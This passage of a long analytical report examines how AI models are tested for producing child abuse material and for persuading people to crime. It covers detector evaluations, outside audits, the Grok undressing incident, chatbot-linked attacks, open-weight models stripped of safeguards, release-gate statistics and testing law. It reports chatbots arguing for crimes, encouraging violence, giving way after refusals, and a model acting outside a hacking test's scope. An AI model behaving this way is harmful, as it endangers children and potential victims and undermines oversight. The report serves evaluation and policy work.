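| Which of the seven categories | 0.976 | 0.986 |

A classifier that combined both methods scored 0.993 to 0.995 on the seven categories, so each method detects something the other misses. The comparison may slightly understate how well Gaussian probing works, because Africa and colleagues recorded activity from one part of the model, whereas Suriyakumar and colleagues needed to combine several layers to get the best results.

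When Africa and colleagues applied the age classifier to 627 adapters on unrelated subjects, it made no confident mistakes. By the zero-failure formula, the false-alarm rate on similar material is below about 0.5%. They also made 270 adapters from mixtures of adult and child faces. The classifier's estimate rose steadily with the share of child images and passed the halfway point when they made up about 55% of the mixture. A platform could lower the threshold to catch adapters with a smaller share, but it would get more false alarms.

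Some adapters appear harmless until the user types a secret trigger word. Africa and colleagues built 60 adapters that generated images of a particular age group only when triggered this way. The classifier could still identify the hidden age group, with an average score of 0.83. It scored 0.96 for children but only 0.68 for youths, the group between children and adults. The low score for youths is a serious weakness if it carries over to real cases, because many abuse images show teenagers. It is still some improvement over an ordinary output test, which would probably miss all of these adapters unless the tester guessed the word.

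The method also worked when the researchers added random noise to the weights, rescaled them or stored them less precisely. They report that two other evasion techniques, whose details they withhold, were moderately effective, so a determined offender could probably avoid detection some of the time.

The largest gap in the study by Africa and colleagues is that they did not test their method on a CSAM adapter. Their classifier recognises adapters that depict children, which include adapters for illustrating picture books. To find CSAM, it would have to recognise children and sexual content in the same adapter, and the combination may differ from what it would learn from each separately. Suriyakumar and colleagues did use CSAM adapters, but they had only 126, far fewer than the number of other adapters in the Africa study. An authorised organisation could fill much of the gap by running Africa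 and colleagues' method on those CSAM adapters.

Both methods still require legal permission. A person has to possess an adapter to examine it, and possessing one made for CSAM will be a crime under the new British offence. A hosting site has some protection while it doesn't know what a file contains, but it has to remove the file promptly once it knows. An independent researcher who deliberately collected such adapters would need another defence, which an authorisation under the testing power could provide.

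### Why these methods can't yet clear a general model

Both methods work by comparison, which suits adapters because each is a small change to a known model, usually for one purpose, and there are thousands of others to compare it with. A new general-purpose image model doesn't modify a known model in this way. It has learned from a very wide range of pictures, and its ability to make abuse images may come from combining lawful things rather than from any abuse images in its training data. Suriyakumar and colleagues restrict their method to adapters trained directly on the harmful content, and leave open whether a similar method could work on a whole model. Their method also doesn't cover adapters that become harmful only when combined.

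Examples are also scarce. To train a classifier for whole models, researchers would need many models that can make CSAM and many that can't, all reliably labeled. Labeling them would usually mean running the illegal test.

The methods are therefore most useful to hosting sites, after a base model is public. They could help a developer before release only if it plans to publish its own adapters or let customers upload theirs. For a new image model, a developer without legal authorisation has to rely on lawful proxies and separate tests of its filters. Neither method applies to a chatbot that argues for child abuse in words, but the developer can test that directly by reading the chatbot's replies.

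## What outside audits and incidents reveal about released models

Once a model is public, outsiders can test it without the developer's permission, and some of its failures become news. Three groups published large audits of released models in the autumn of 2026. None repeated APE's test of whether a model will argue for a serious crime when told to, but one examined whether chatbots make an angry user more extreme.

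### Elevate and radicalisation

Elevate, a benchmark from the Christchurch Call Foundation, tested 11 chatbots. The foundation grew out of an agreement between governments and technology companies after a terrorist murdered 51 people at two New Zealand mosques in 2019. In *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026), the foundation's adviser Mackenzie Rice explains that most previous work looked at whether chatbots help with attacks, such as by planning them or making propaganda. The foundation wanted to study an earlier stage, when a person's motivation to cause harm is still developing.

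Windeler and Rice describe the method in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* The team writes messages that someone vulnerable to radicalisation might send, and a panel that includes people who work with former extremists checks that the messages are realistic. A simulated user then talks with the chatbot for several turns, and judges score the chatbot's replies against a rubric.

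In some conversations the simulated user wants information, and the chatbot should recognise the danger and refuse or withhold part of the answer. These conversations mostly test for direct help. In others the user airs a grievance, and the chatbot should avoid pushing them further into an extremist ideology. No one tells the chatbot to persuade, so the grievance conversations test for unprompted influence, which APE's main test leaves out.

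A chatbot fails a conversation if a majority of the judges fail it. Rice says the judges brought different views of what counts as harm, so the same chatbot could look safe or dangerous depending on the rule for combining their votes. If three judges each had an independent 40% chance of failing a borderline conversation, the chatbot would fail 35% of such conversations under majority rule, 6% if a fail had to be unanimous, and 78% if one objection were enough.

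An earlier audit found both kinds of behaviour that Elevate's grievance conversations test for. ISD's *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026) tested general and companion chatbots on antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* describes two of the conversations. Arya, a chatbot from the social network Gab, urged a user who feared migrant crime to take up arms and organise others. Nomi, a companion chatbot, argued with a user hostile to feminism but gave in after ten exchanges. A test that stopped after three replies, as APE does, could have recorded Nomi arguing back and missed that it later gave in.

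### Tech Against Terrorism and requests for help

Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, tests whether models will help someone who is preparing an attack. It published a pilot in July 2026 and a larger round of tests in October.

The pilot covered 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. *Guardrails Under Test*, the pilot team's longer account, reports that the team graded nearly 2,500 replies to single questions, with no jailbreaks or follow-up. The team wrote three versions of each request, one with a harmful purpose, one with a research purpose and one with no stated purpose. They then compared the replies with what a competent person could find through web searches in a similar amount of time.

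About a third of the replies gave an attacker useful help beyond what a search would provide. Models refused fully in 57% of cases. In another 15%, they began with a refusal or warning but then supplied the content, so a grader that read only the first sentence would have missed those failures. Stating a research purpose instead of an openly harmful one raised compliance from 17% to 42%. Anthropic found a similar weakness in its own child-safety conversations.

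Responses also varied by topic, with models refusing about 80% of requests about explosives but complying with roughly two thirds of those about operational security and planning. The test's makers infer that models had been trained to refuse the questions their developers expected. This fits the gap that Kowal and colleagues found between direct help and persuasion.

The pilot's ranking is approximate because it is based on an average of about 92 replies per model. For a model that complied a third of the time, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points. Claude, from Anthropic, and Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, closely followed by the Chinese model MiniMax. The two lowest-ranked models had had their safeguards deliberately removed, and two Mistral models ranked just above them.

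The October round rated more than 130 models on hundreds of requests, and three in five failed. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, a model fails if it gives one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject or scores below 90 out of 100 overall.

Failing a model for one answer is reasonable when the harm is so serious, but it makes the result depend on the number of requests. A model that failed 1% of independent mass-casualty requests would have a 63% chance of failing a test with 100 of them and a 10% chance with ten. The sample also included models with their safeguards removed, all of which failed, so the overall failure rate of three in five may not hold for the chatbots people ordinarily use.

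### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched its index on 1 December 2026. According to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines four public tests with one of its own, which checks whether models still refuse when common jailbreak techniques are used. The index covers 56 models.

The index rewards a model both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones on similar subjects, because a model that refused everything would otherwise come first. Refusals count for more. Suppose, for illustration, that they counted for two thirds of the score:

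| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 60% | 86% |
| B | 90% | 95% | 92% |

Model B would rank higher even though it complied with ten times as many harmful requests. A company choosing a customer-service chatbot might reasonably prefer B, but someone worried about abuse should look at the refusal rate separately.

The index starts with harms that almost everyone condemns, and its plan includes child safety. It deliberately leaves out manipulation, on the grounds that the right response is a matter of judgement. That is a sensible reason to postpone testing persuasion about tax policy, but not to leave out persuasion to abuse a child, which almost everyone condemns.

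### Why the rankings disagree

Other audits give results that seem to conflict with these. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested ten popular chatbots with CNN in late 2025. Researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios about planning shootings, assassinations and bombings, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Eight of the ten chatbots would help. Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time, and only Claude reliably discouraged the would-be attacker.

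IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that Meta AI helped in nearly every interaction, yet Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 in Tech Against Terrorism's October test. Both results can be correct because Llama 3.1 8B is a small model that anyone can run, while Meta AI is an app with its own model and instructions. A blunt request from a self-declared terrorist is also easier to recognise than a conversation with an angry teenager.

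| Audit | Simulated user | How the audit scores a model | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevate | Seeks information or airs a grievance | Majority of judges, per conversation | Escalation, some direct help |
| Tech Against Terrorism, October | Plans an attack | One serious failure, or a score under 90, fails the model | Direct help |
| Artificial Analysis | Sends harmful and harmless requests | Combined score | Direct help |
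| CCDH and CNN | Teenage boy planning violence | Whether replies help or discourage | Direct help, some encouragement |

The test setup also affects how open-weight models compare with others. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' services and runs open-weight models without safety filters. Testing without filters reflects what a determined attacker could do, but it can make an open-weight model look worse than an app that runs the same model behind a filter.

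An audit that tests whether a chatbot ever helps will also look harsher than one that measures how often it does. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office got four leading chatbots to supply information for hypothetical attacks after they initially refused. This shows that the refusals can fail, but it doesn't show that they usually do.

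Claude did well in both the Tech Against Terrorism pilot and the CCDH test, which is some evidence that a model that resists requests for direct help in one test tends to resist them in others. These results are weaker evidence about persuasion, because GPT-4o refused every direct request in Kowal and colleagues' paired test but still argued for most of the same crimes.

### Grok's images of women and children

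In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, to undress people in photographs. The requests and images appeared publicly on X. NAAG, the association of American state attorneys general, cites an estimate that Grok produced three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children.

The estimate of three million images in 11 days, or about 1,900 every ten minutes, is uncertain. In *The Policy Implications of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'* (Hendrix, 2026), an interview with Riana Pfefferkorn, Hendrix cites a Reuters count of 102 requests in ten minutes to put people in bikinis. Grok complied with about one in five. Reuters counted one kind of request during one short period, so the figures don't contradict each other, but the gap is a reason not to treat three million as precise. NAAG describes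 the 23,000 images as CSAM, although a sexualised picture of a child doesn't always meet the legal definition.

There is little public evidence about what xAI tested before release, but there is better evidence that people at the company had seen the danger. Months earlier, about a dozen xAI workers had spoken to Business Insider, and people training the chatbot described many requests for AI-generated CSAM. Grok had also offered a "Spicy Mode" for adult content. The Atlantic reported that an autumn 2025 update to Grok's system prompt placed no restrictions on fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes.

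Pfefferkorn points out in the interview that American law makes it risky to test directly for CSAM. But xAI could have tested much of this behaviour lawfully. Testers could have used clothed photographs supplied by adult volunteers to check whether Grok would undress people on request. With the image generator disconnected, they could also have checked whether the system recognised children in ordinary photographs and blocked requests to change their clothes. The legal risk therefore doesn't explain why such a basic safeguard failed.

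xAI's early response was dismissive. It answered Reuters with an automatic message accusing the traditional media of lying, and Musk reportedly posted laughing emojis in response to some of the edited images. Grok's account posted an apology for a sexualised image of two girls, with estimated ages of 12 to 16, and a statement that xAI was reviewing its safeguards. A user had prompted the chatbot to write the post, so it is poor evidence of what xAI believed or was doing.

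Authorities abroad reacted within days. French ministers reported the images to prosecutors, and Britain's regulator, Ofcom, publicly raised the possibility of prosecution. Indian officials reportedly ordered corrective action and threatened X and its compliance officers with legal action. In the United States, 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI asking it to remove the images and suspend the users who had made them. X had by then announced new safeguards, and the attorneys general asked that these reduce the abuse instead of just putting it behind a paywall.

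### Violence after conversations with chatbots

Several attackers have used chatbots, but most of the evidence is about planning rather than persuasion. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes three cases.

- **Las Vegas, January 2025.** Investigators' logs showed that the man behind an explosion in a Tesla Cybertruck had used ChatGPT to look for guidance on explosives and on avoiding the police.
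- **Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025.** A 16-year-old stabbed three female classmates after spending months refining a manifesto and a plan with a chatbot, according to the Global Network on Extremism and Technology.
- **Tumbler Ridge, Canada, February 2026.** The family of a child whom an 18-year-old critically wounded in a mass shooting sued OpenAI over the attacker's use of ChatGPT.

The Las Vegas account is based on an investigation and the Finnish account on researchers' analysis, but the claims about Tumbler Ridge are allegations. Windeler and Rice add that the attacker allegedly planned the shooting with ChatGPT, and that OpenAI didn't contact local police although its safety team had recommended doing so. If that is right, OpenAI noticed the danger after release and didn't act on it, a failure that better pre-release testing would not have fixed.

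None of these accounts establishes that a chatbot gave someone the wish to kill. A chatbot that helps refine a manifesto for months may strengthen the writer's resolve, but the writer may already have intended to kill before the conversation began. To tell whether the chatbot changed the person's intentions, an investigator would need the full conversation and evidence of what the person believed before it. Even then, the investigator could not know what the person would have done without the chatbot.

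Audits give clearer evidence that chatbots sometimes encourage violence. IBTimes UK reports that Character.AI encouraged violence without prompting in seven cases in the CCDH test. The test's users were researchers, so it doesn't show how such encouragement affects people.

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports more than 30 known plots and attacks in which someone got practical help from AI, and links them to more than 70 deaths. This doesn't mean that AI caused those deaths. The count also lags behind events because many cases become public only when they reach court.

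### What reports of abuse material count

American technology companies report suspected child sexual abuse to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, about 4,700 reports in 2023 involved generative AI. By 2025 the number had reached 400,000, of which NCMEC considered more than 182,000 actionable.

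Other totals, published by NAAG, are much higher, rising from 67,000 reports in 2024 to over 1.5 million in 2025. Scans of training data could explain part of the difference. A developer may find old abuse photographs among the images it has collected for training and report them. Counting those reports as AI-related would raise the total even if nobody had misused a model. NAAG doesn't break down its figures by source, so it is unclear how many reports came from such scans. The 1.5 million reports should therefore not be read as 1.5 million AI-generated images.

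A report can also record a safeguard that worked, because the CyberTipline receives reports of people who upload known abuse images to a chatbot or ask it for illegal content even when the model refuses. Google reported more than 600 uploads of apparent CSAM to its AI products in 2024. OpenAI sent about 80 times as many reports in one part of 2025 as in the same part of 2024. Some of that increase may reflect more users or better detection, and a law passed in 2024 had widened what companies must report.

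British figures rose far more slowly. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI releases a new safety blueprint*, the Internet Watch Foundation counted over 8,000 reports of AI-generated abuse content in the first half of 2025, 14% more than a year earlier. The two organisations count different things, and neither trend measures how much abuse material people are making. The reports are more useful for finding victims and offenders than for judging whether a model should have passed its tests. Judging a model would require each report to state which version was involved and whether it had produced anything illegal.

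### Open-weight models altered after release

Someone who makes abuse images on their own computer may never appear in these counts, because no company sees the request. They can also alter the model, and a developer's tests of the weights it published don't reliably show how an altered copy will behave.

Kitson (2026), in *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests*, reports that Llama 3.1 8B's score on Tech Against Terrorism's test fell from 97 out of 100 to about 3 after somebody removed its safeguards. The altered version gave details on financing terrorism, carrying out attacks and promoting extremist ideas. The unaltered model had almost always refused to argue for serious crimes in Kowal and colleagues' study. A developer could therefore have run both tests, got excellent results and still released a model that others could easily turn into a tool for recruitment.

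In the pilot, two altered models complied with 89% and 100% of requests. *Guardrails Under Test* notes that altering a model can also worsen its performance, and that the process is less certain for the largest models. But people have removed the safeguards from large open-weight models within days of release, and researchers have done so with a trillion-parameter model.

Tech Against Terrorism found more than 29,000 repositories on the hosting site Hugging Face that advertised models without censorship or safety measures. This figure doesn't measure the number of distinct models or dangerous users, and many people want an uncensored model for fiction or privacy. Apart from one extremist chatbot, Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that extremist organisations were using such models, though private use on someone's own computer would be hard to detect.

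Image models have the same weakness. Pfefferkorn told Hendrix that developers of "nudify" apps, which undress people in photographs, have largely built them on open-weight image models, usually Stable Diffusion 1.5. Hosting sites can check for adapters trained on abuse images, but only after the base model has been released.

### Detection after release

Companies that run a model on their own servers can still watch for misuse. OpenAI compares uploaded images with digital fingerprints of known CSAM and uses a classifier from the non-profit Thorn to look for new material, according to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation and abuse*. A newly generated image has no known fingerprint, so only the classifier can detect it.

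On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released its own classifier free of charge to vetted organisations. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. OpenAI also said a flagged image was about twice as likely to contain abuse, which follows from finding about the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags.

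Reviewers at fal, an early partner that hosts AI models, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new CSAM. SafetyKit, another early partner, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because fal's 72% measures how often a high-confidence flag was right, not how many abuse images the classifier missed.

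Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the main signal caught 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. The share it missed was therefore 2.5 to 4 times as large for images tagged as Black. If a service had a request filter that let through 2% of illegal requests, used this classifier to check finished images, and had the same miss rates on AI-generated images, at most about 0.8% of illegal requests would produce an image for those tagged as Black, compared with 0.2% to 0.3% for the other groups.

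Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI with publishing the disparity. Other developers of such classifiers don't publish comparable figures, so their classifiers could be better or worse. Organisations that use OpenAI's classifier now know where they most need additional checks.

OpenAI also added warnings to ChatGPT for people who try to find abuse material. The warnings explain the consequences and point to sources of help. OpenAI then deletes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours, and repeated violations can lead to account closure or a report to the authorities. Researchers at the universities of Kent and Tasmania independently evaluated a trial of deterrent messages, but Newsroom America does not report the result. To measure whether the warnings work, OpenAI would need to know whether people stopped looking or moved to another service, because attempts on ChatGPT could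 fall in either case.

### What the public record leaves out

Counting public incidents can't show whether pre-release testing usually fails. An incident becomes public only if somebody notices the behaviour after release, either because testing missed it or because the developer released the model anyway. When a developer finds a model that argues for child abuse and retrains it, there is normally no victim, lawsuit or news report. Meta's red-team results for a product it says it never launched are a rare exception.

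Let H be the number of harmful behaviours present in models before release, c the share that testing stops, and v the share of the rest that becomes public. Then

known incidents = H × (1 − c) × v

The same number of known incidents can be consistent with very different success rates in testing. Suppose there were ten known incidents and half of all misses became public, so that testing missed 20 harmful behaviours. Testing would have stopped half of all harmful behaviours if the models had started with 40, and 99% if they had started with 2,000.

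Audits avoid part of this problem because auditors test models whether or not anything has gone wrong. They can estimate how many released models still have a given behaviour. But auditors too see only released models, so they can't count the failures that developers fixed before release.

Some types of harm are also more likely to become public than others. Grok's images appeared on a social network, where journalists could count them. A chatbot that slowly talks someone into a crime does so in private, and the person may never mention the conversation or realise that it influenced them. The small number of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that such persuasion is rare.

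## What earlier and more consistent detection would require

A developer can find out within minutes whether a model will argue for serious crimes. Gemini 3 Pro argued for about 90% of APE's harmful statements at low reasoning effort, so testing a dozen statements would have been enough to reveal the problem. More consistent detection mainly requires every developer to run such a test on the right version and act on the result. Outside testers could check that developers do this, and the law could require it, but both outside testing and the law currently have large gaps.

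### What developers can change

Developers should test persuasion and direct help separately and publish a score for each, broken down by category, so that refusals of direct requests can't hide a failure like GPT-4o's. APE's five harmful categories are a good start, but developers would have to add common crimes such as fraud and theft.

Testing can begin during post-training. Kowal and colleagues report that a full run of APE takes about 10 minutes for a model behind an API and 30 minutes for one running on a single local chip. With only 20 statements in each harmful category, a clean result can't rule out an attempt rate of up to about 14% in that category. That is too high for a release decision but good enough for a quick check on each new version. A model with a 50% attempt rate would produce a clean result on 20 independent statements only about once in a million runs. Frequent checks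 also make the cause of a failure easier to find, because developers know what they have changed since the last clean result.

The final test should use the version and settings that the public will get. A developer that offers two levels of reasoning effort, each through an app and an API, has four configurations to test. It also has to repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the system prompt or the filters, because Gemini's attempt rate varied sharply between versions.

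Developers also need to publish what they tested and how. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, an evaluation should disclose the system tested, the tools it had, the methods and resources the testers used, and how they checked the results. Reports on persuasion tests should also include the reasoning effort, the system prompt and the grader's error rates. Without these details, nobody could tell whether a later audit contradicted the developer's result or tested something else.

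Earlier and more consistent detection would not require developers to adopt new standards of behaviour. Kowal and colleagues compared the replies they collected with the published policies of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that the replies clearly violated those policies.

### A worked release gate

Suppose a developer will release a model only if it can show, with 95% confidence, that the attempt rate is below 1% in each of APE's five harmful categories. If the model makes no attempts at all, the zero-failure formula gives the number of prompts needed per category:

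0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The developer therefore needs 299 independent prompts in each category, or 1,495 in all. Testing five categories doesn't require extra prompts in each, because a model must pass all five tests, and one with an attempt rate of 1% or more in any category has at most a 5% chance of passing that category's test.

APE has 600 statements, so at the same speed, testing 1,495 statements would take about 25 minutes through an API or 75 minutes on a local chip. It would cost about $13, based on what Inspect Evals paid for its one-round runs. Testing all four configurations would take under two hours through an API and cost about $50.

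Writing the prompts would take longer than running them. When Kowal and colleagues asked a model for harmful statements directly, it often repeated itself. They got better results by asking for 20 short descriptions per category and then having the model expand each into a sentence. A release gate would need about 15 times as many statements, and people would have to remove any that only reworded others.

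A rule that allows no failures also blocks many good models. If a model's true attempt rate were 0.1% in every category, it would have a 22% chance of passing all 1,495 prompts. The developer can fix this by allowing a few failures and using more prompts.

| Attempts allowed per category | Prompts per category | Prompts in all | Chance that a model with a 0.1% attempt rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
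| 0 | 299 | 1,495 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 2,365 | 65% |
| 2 | 628 | 3,140 | 88% |

All three rules give 95% assurance that the rate is below 1%. The last one seems best because 3,140 prompts would still take less than an hour through an API.

If a persuasion grader were as accurate as GPT-5.4 was at labelling comments on scientific papers, it would wrongly flag about 48 of 1,495 harmless replies, so people would have to read every flagged reply before counting it as a failure. The grader would also miss about 13% of real attempts, so a clean result would require 343 prompts per category instead of 299.

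Before it sees any results, the developer has to settle the rest of the rule, including which settings count, what happens if a result is inconclusive, and who can overrule the gate. The developer also needs a rule on retesting. Suppose a model had an attempt rate of exactly 1% in one category and zero in the others, and the developer kept making small changes that left those rates the same. Under the rule that allows no failures, the model would have about a 22% chance of passing at least once in five tries. A developer should use new prompts and require a larger test after each failure.

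A 1% limit would have stopped both GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro, but it doesn't make a model safe. Someone who asked for a million persuasive messages could still get up to 10,000. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the developer would need 2,995 clean prompts per category, or about 15,000 in all. Running them through an API would take roughly four hours, so computing time is not a good reason to settle for 1%.

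### What outside testers need

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides outside access into access to the model, information about it, and time. With black-box access, testers can only send prompts and read replies. Grey-box access gives them some view of the model's internals, and white-box access lets them examine the internals fully and fine-tune the model. Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access would help testers find dangerous capabilities they would otherwise miss.

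Measuring attempt rates requires less. APE needs only black-box access, provided testers get the model with its normal safeguards and system prompt. Deeper access would help them check whether the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. They also need information that developers often withhold, such as which settings the public will get.

Outside testers usually have days rather than weeks to test a model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. A week is plenty of time to run APE, but it is probably too short to design a new test, read hundreds of long conversations, and let the developer retrain the model and test it again. Longer testing would take up more of the developer's staff time and could delay the release.

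Testers also need the final version of the model, which may not exist until a few days before release. They could do the slow work on an earlier version and repeat the automated tests on the final one. This would have been useful for Gemini 3 Pro, whose outside testers used a "similar earlier version".

So that developers can't suppress results, a contract could let testers publish attempt rates by category without the developer's approval, after a short delay for fixes. The testers wouldn't have to publish the prompts or replies. UK AISI describes a wider tension between openness about methods and the risk that others will reproduce dangerous capabilities, but a percentage for each category reveals very little that an offender could use.

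Evaluators should also be funded independently of the developer. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a forum post, proposes that no evaluator should depend on a single funder and that AI companies should hold no seats on evaluators' boards. For American government tests, the Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which don't rely on developers' money. These centres have secure facilities and technical staff, though their experience is in security rather than child protection or persuasion.

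A tester with wider access could leak trade secrets or misuse a model whose safeguards the developer has removed. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks with measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, activity logs and confidentiality agreements.

The tests can also do harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking test in which Claude Mythos 5 had internet access and its hacking safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. After incidents in outside tests of its own models, OpenAI said it would review how it handles requests for internet access and lowered safeguards. A persuasion test with a simulated person needs neither internet access nor lowered safeguards, so incidents like these are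 a poor reason to refuse such a test.

### What access testers get now

AISI tests leading models before release, but it relies on developers to share them voluntarily. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits this testing with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, and points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model.

In September 2026, Anthropic left AISI out of its pre-release testing for the first time, with Claude Mythos 5.1, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. It later emerged that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. An official said the US wanted to secure its own systems first, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute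 tests*. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported on 12 October that the White House had dropped the request.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. Measured from Kelly's report on Mythos 5.1, it lasted more than a month, which is long enough for a developer to release a model and replace it. AISI may not have planned to test Mythos 5.1 for persuasion to crime, but any test that depends on permission could be interrupted in the same way.

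The American government has agreements with more companies. In May 2026, its testing centre, CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The new agreements cover testing both before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. This would let CAISI keep testing a model as it is updated, though CAISI focuses on national security.

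The separate White House framework for testing hacking skills is much less open. The National Security Agency's director both sets the classified standards and decides which models meet them, and the Federation of American Scientists objects that outside experts cannot catch mistakes. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It later declined to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Secrecy makes some sense for hacking tests, but a secret persuasion test would not help parents, schools and companies that build on the model decide whether to use it.

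Private testers depend on invitations too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one framework, apparently Anthropic's, half marks for outside replication, because the company promises to publish important evaluation material but doesn't require outsiders to reproduce its results. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds broad academic agreement that deeper access allows better scrutiny, and a gap between the secure testing systems that are possible and those in use. For persuasion, developers could start with a much simpler step, such as giving outside testers an API key for the final version a week before release.

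### Protection for good-faith testers

Researchers who test without an invitation must wait until a model is released, and they risk losing their accounts. Someone who runs APE's statements on the sexual assault of minors sends a company many requests to promote child abuse, which may look to the company just like an offender's activity.

A safe harbour would protect such testers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for one. It argues that outsiders can test on a larger scale than a company's own staff, come from a wider range of backgrounds, and have no commercial ties to the developer. *FLARE-AI* (2026) describes the precedent in computer security, where similar provisions protect researchers who report flaws responsibly.

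*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says a safe harbour should protect testers from both legal liability and account suspension. In return, testers would have to report their findings responsibly, not take or misuse sensitive information, and obey other laws. Because of that last condition, such a safe harbour wouldn't permit anyone to generate abuse images, which would still need a specific exemption from the criminal law. The safe harbour would cover most persuasion tests, because these produce only text.

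Developers can act without waiting for legislation. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that they can publish testing permissions, set up a channel for reports and promise not to retaliate. A developer could also let researchers register an account in advance, so that its monitoring staff would know what the requests were for. However, a company's promise binds only that company and can't prevent a prosecution.

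### What the law requires in December 2026

No major law in the EU, California or New York clearly requires developers to test whether a chatbot will persuade one person to commit an ordinary crime. Laws on testing mostly concern catastrophes, and child protection laws mostly restrict what a product may do.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring such tests, because it makes developers of the most powerful models test for systemic risks. ComplexDiscovery reports that the EU's July 2026 amendment to the Act left these developers' core duties and deadlines unchanged. The code of practice that accompanies the Act names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must always assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, hacking and loss of control. But it defines harmful manipulation as manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. A campaign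 to recruit thousands of people for violence could qualify, but talking one person into an assault probably wouldn't.

The code also asks signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues criticise it for not specifying what that means in practice. Signatories must keep a model's documentation up to date and preserve it for at least ten years after the first release, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, but they don't have to publish it.

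The European Commission can also evaluate models itself. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of AI, welcomed draft rules that would let the Commission examine a model's weights and have every level of access that the developer's employees have. That is far more access than AISI can demand, but the Commission would still have to choose to test for persuasion to crime.

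Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, explains that the ban uses the definition in the EU's 2011 directive and allows a "without right" defence under national law. That definition covers visual material, so the ban doesn't apply to a chatbot that argues for abuse in words. An older part of the Act bans systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. This could apply to some persuasion to crime, but an open argument for violence might involve no deception. Both bans give developers a reason to test their models, but neither prescribes a test.

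California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The largest of these developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new or substantially modified model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through routes such as weapons of mass destruction or a model acting without human oversight. Persuading someone to abuse a child falls well outside this definition. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also focuses on large-scale harm.

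Some online-safety rules cover child abuse or crime. California's SB 243 requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop their companion chatbots from telling users known to be minors to engage in sexual conduct, but it doesn't require companies to test those measures before release. Australia's online-safety standards call for high-risk generative AI services to regularly review and test their models for the risk of producing material such as child sexual exploitation or pro-terror content. This is the nearest thing to a child-safety testing duty, but the testing doesn't necessarily have to happen before release. Britain could create a comparable duty by extending the Online Safety Act to more AI services.

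| Law | Test before release? | Persuasion to crime or child abuse? |
|---|---|---|
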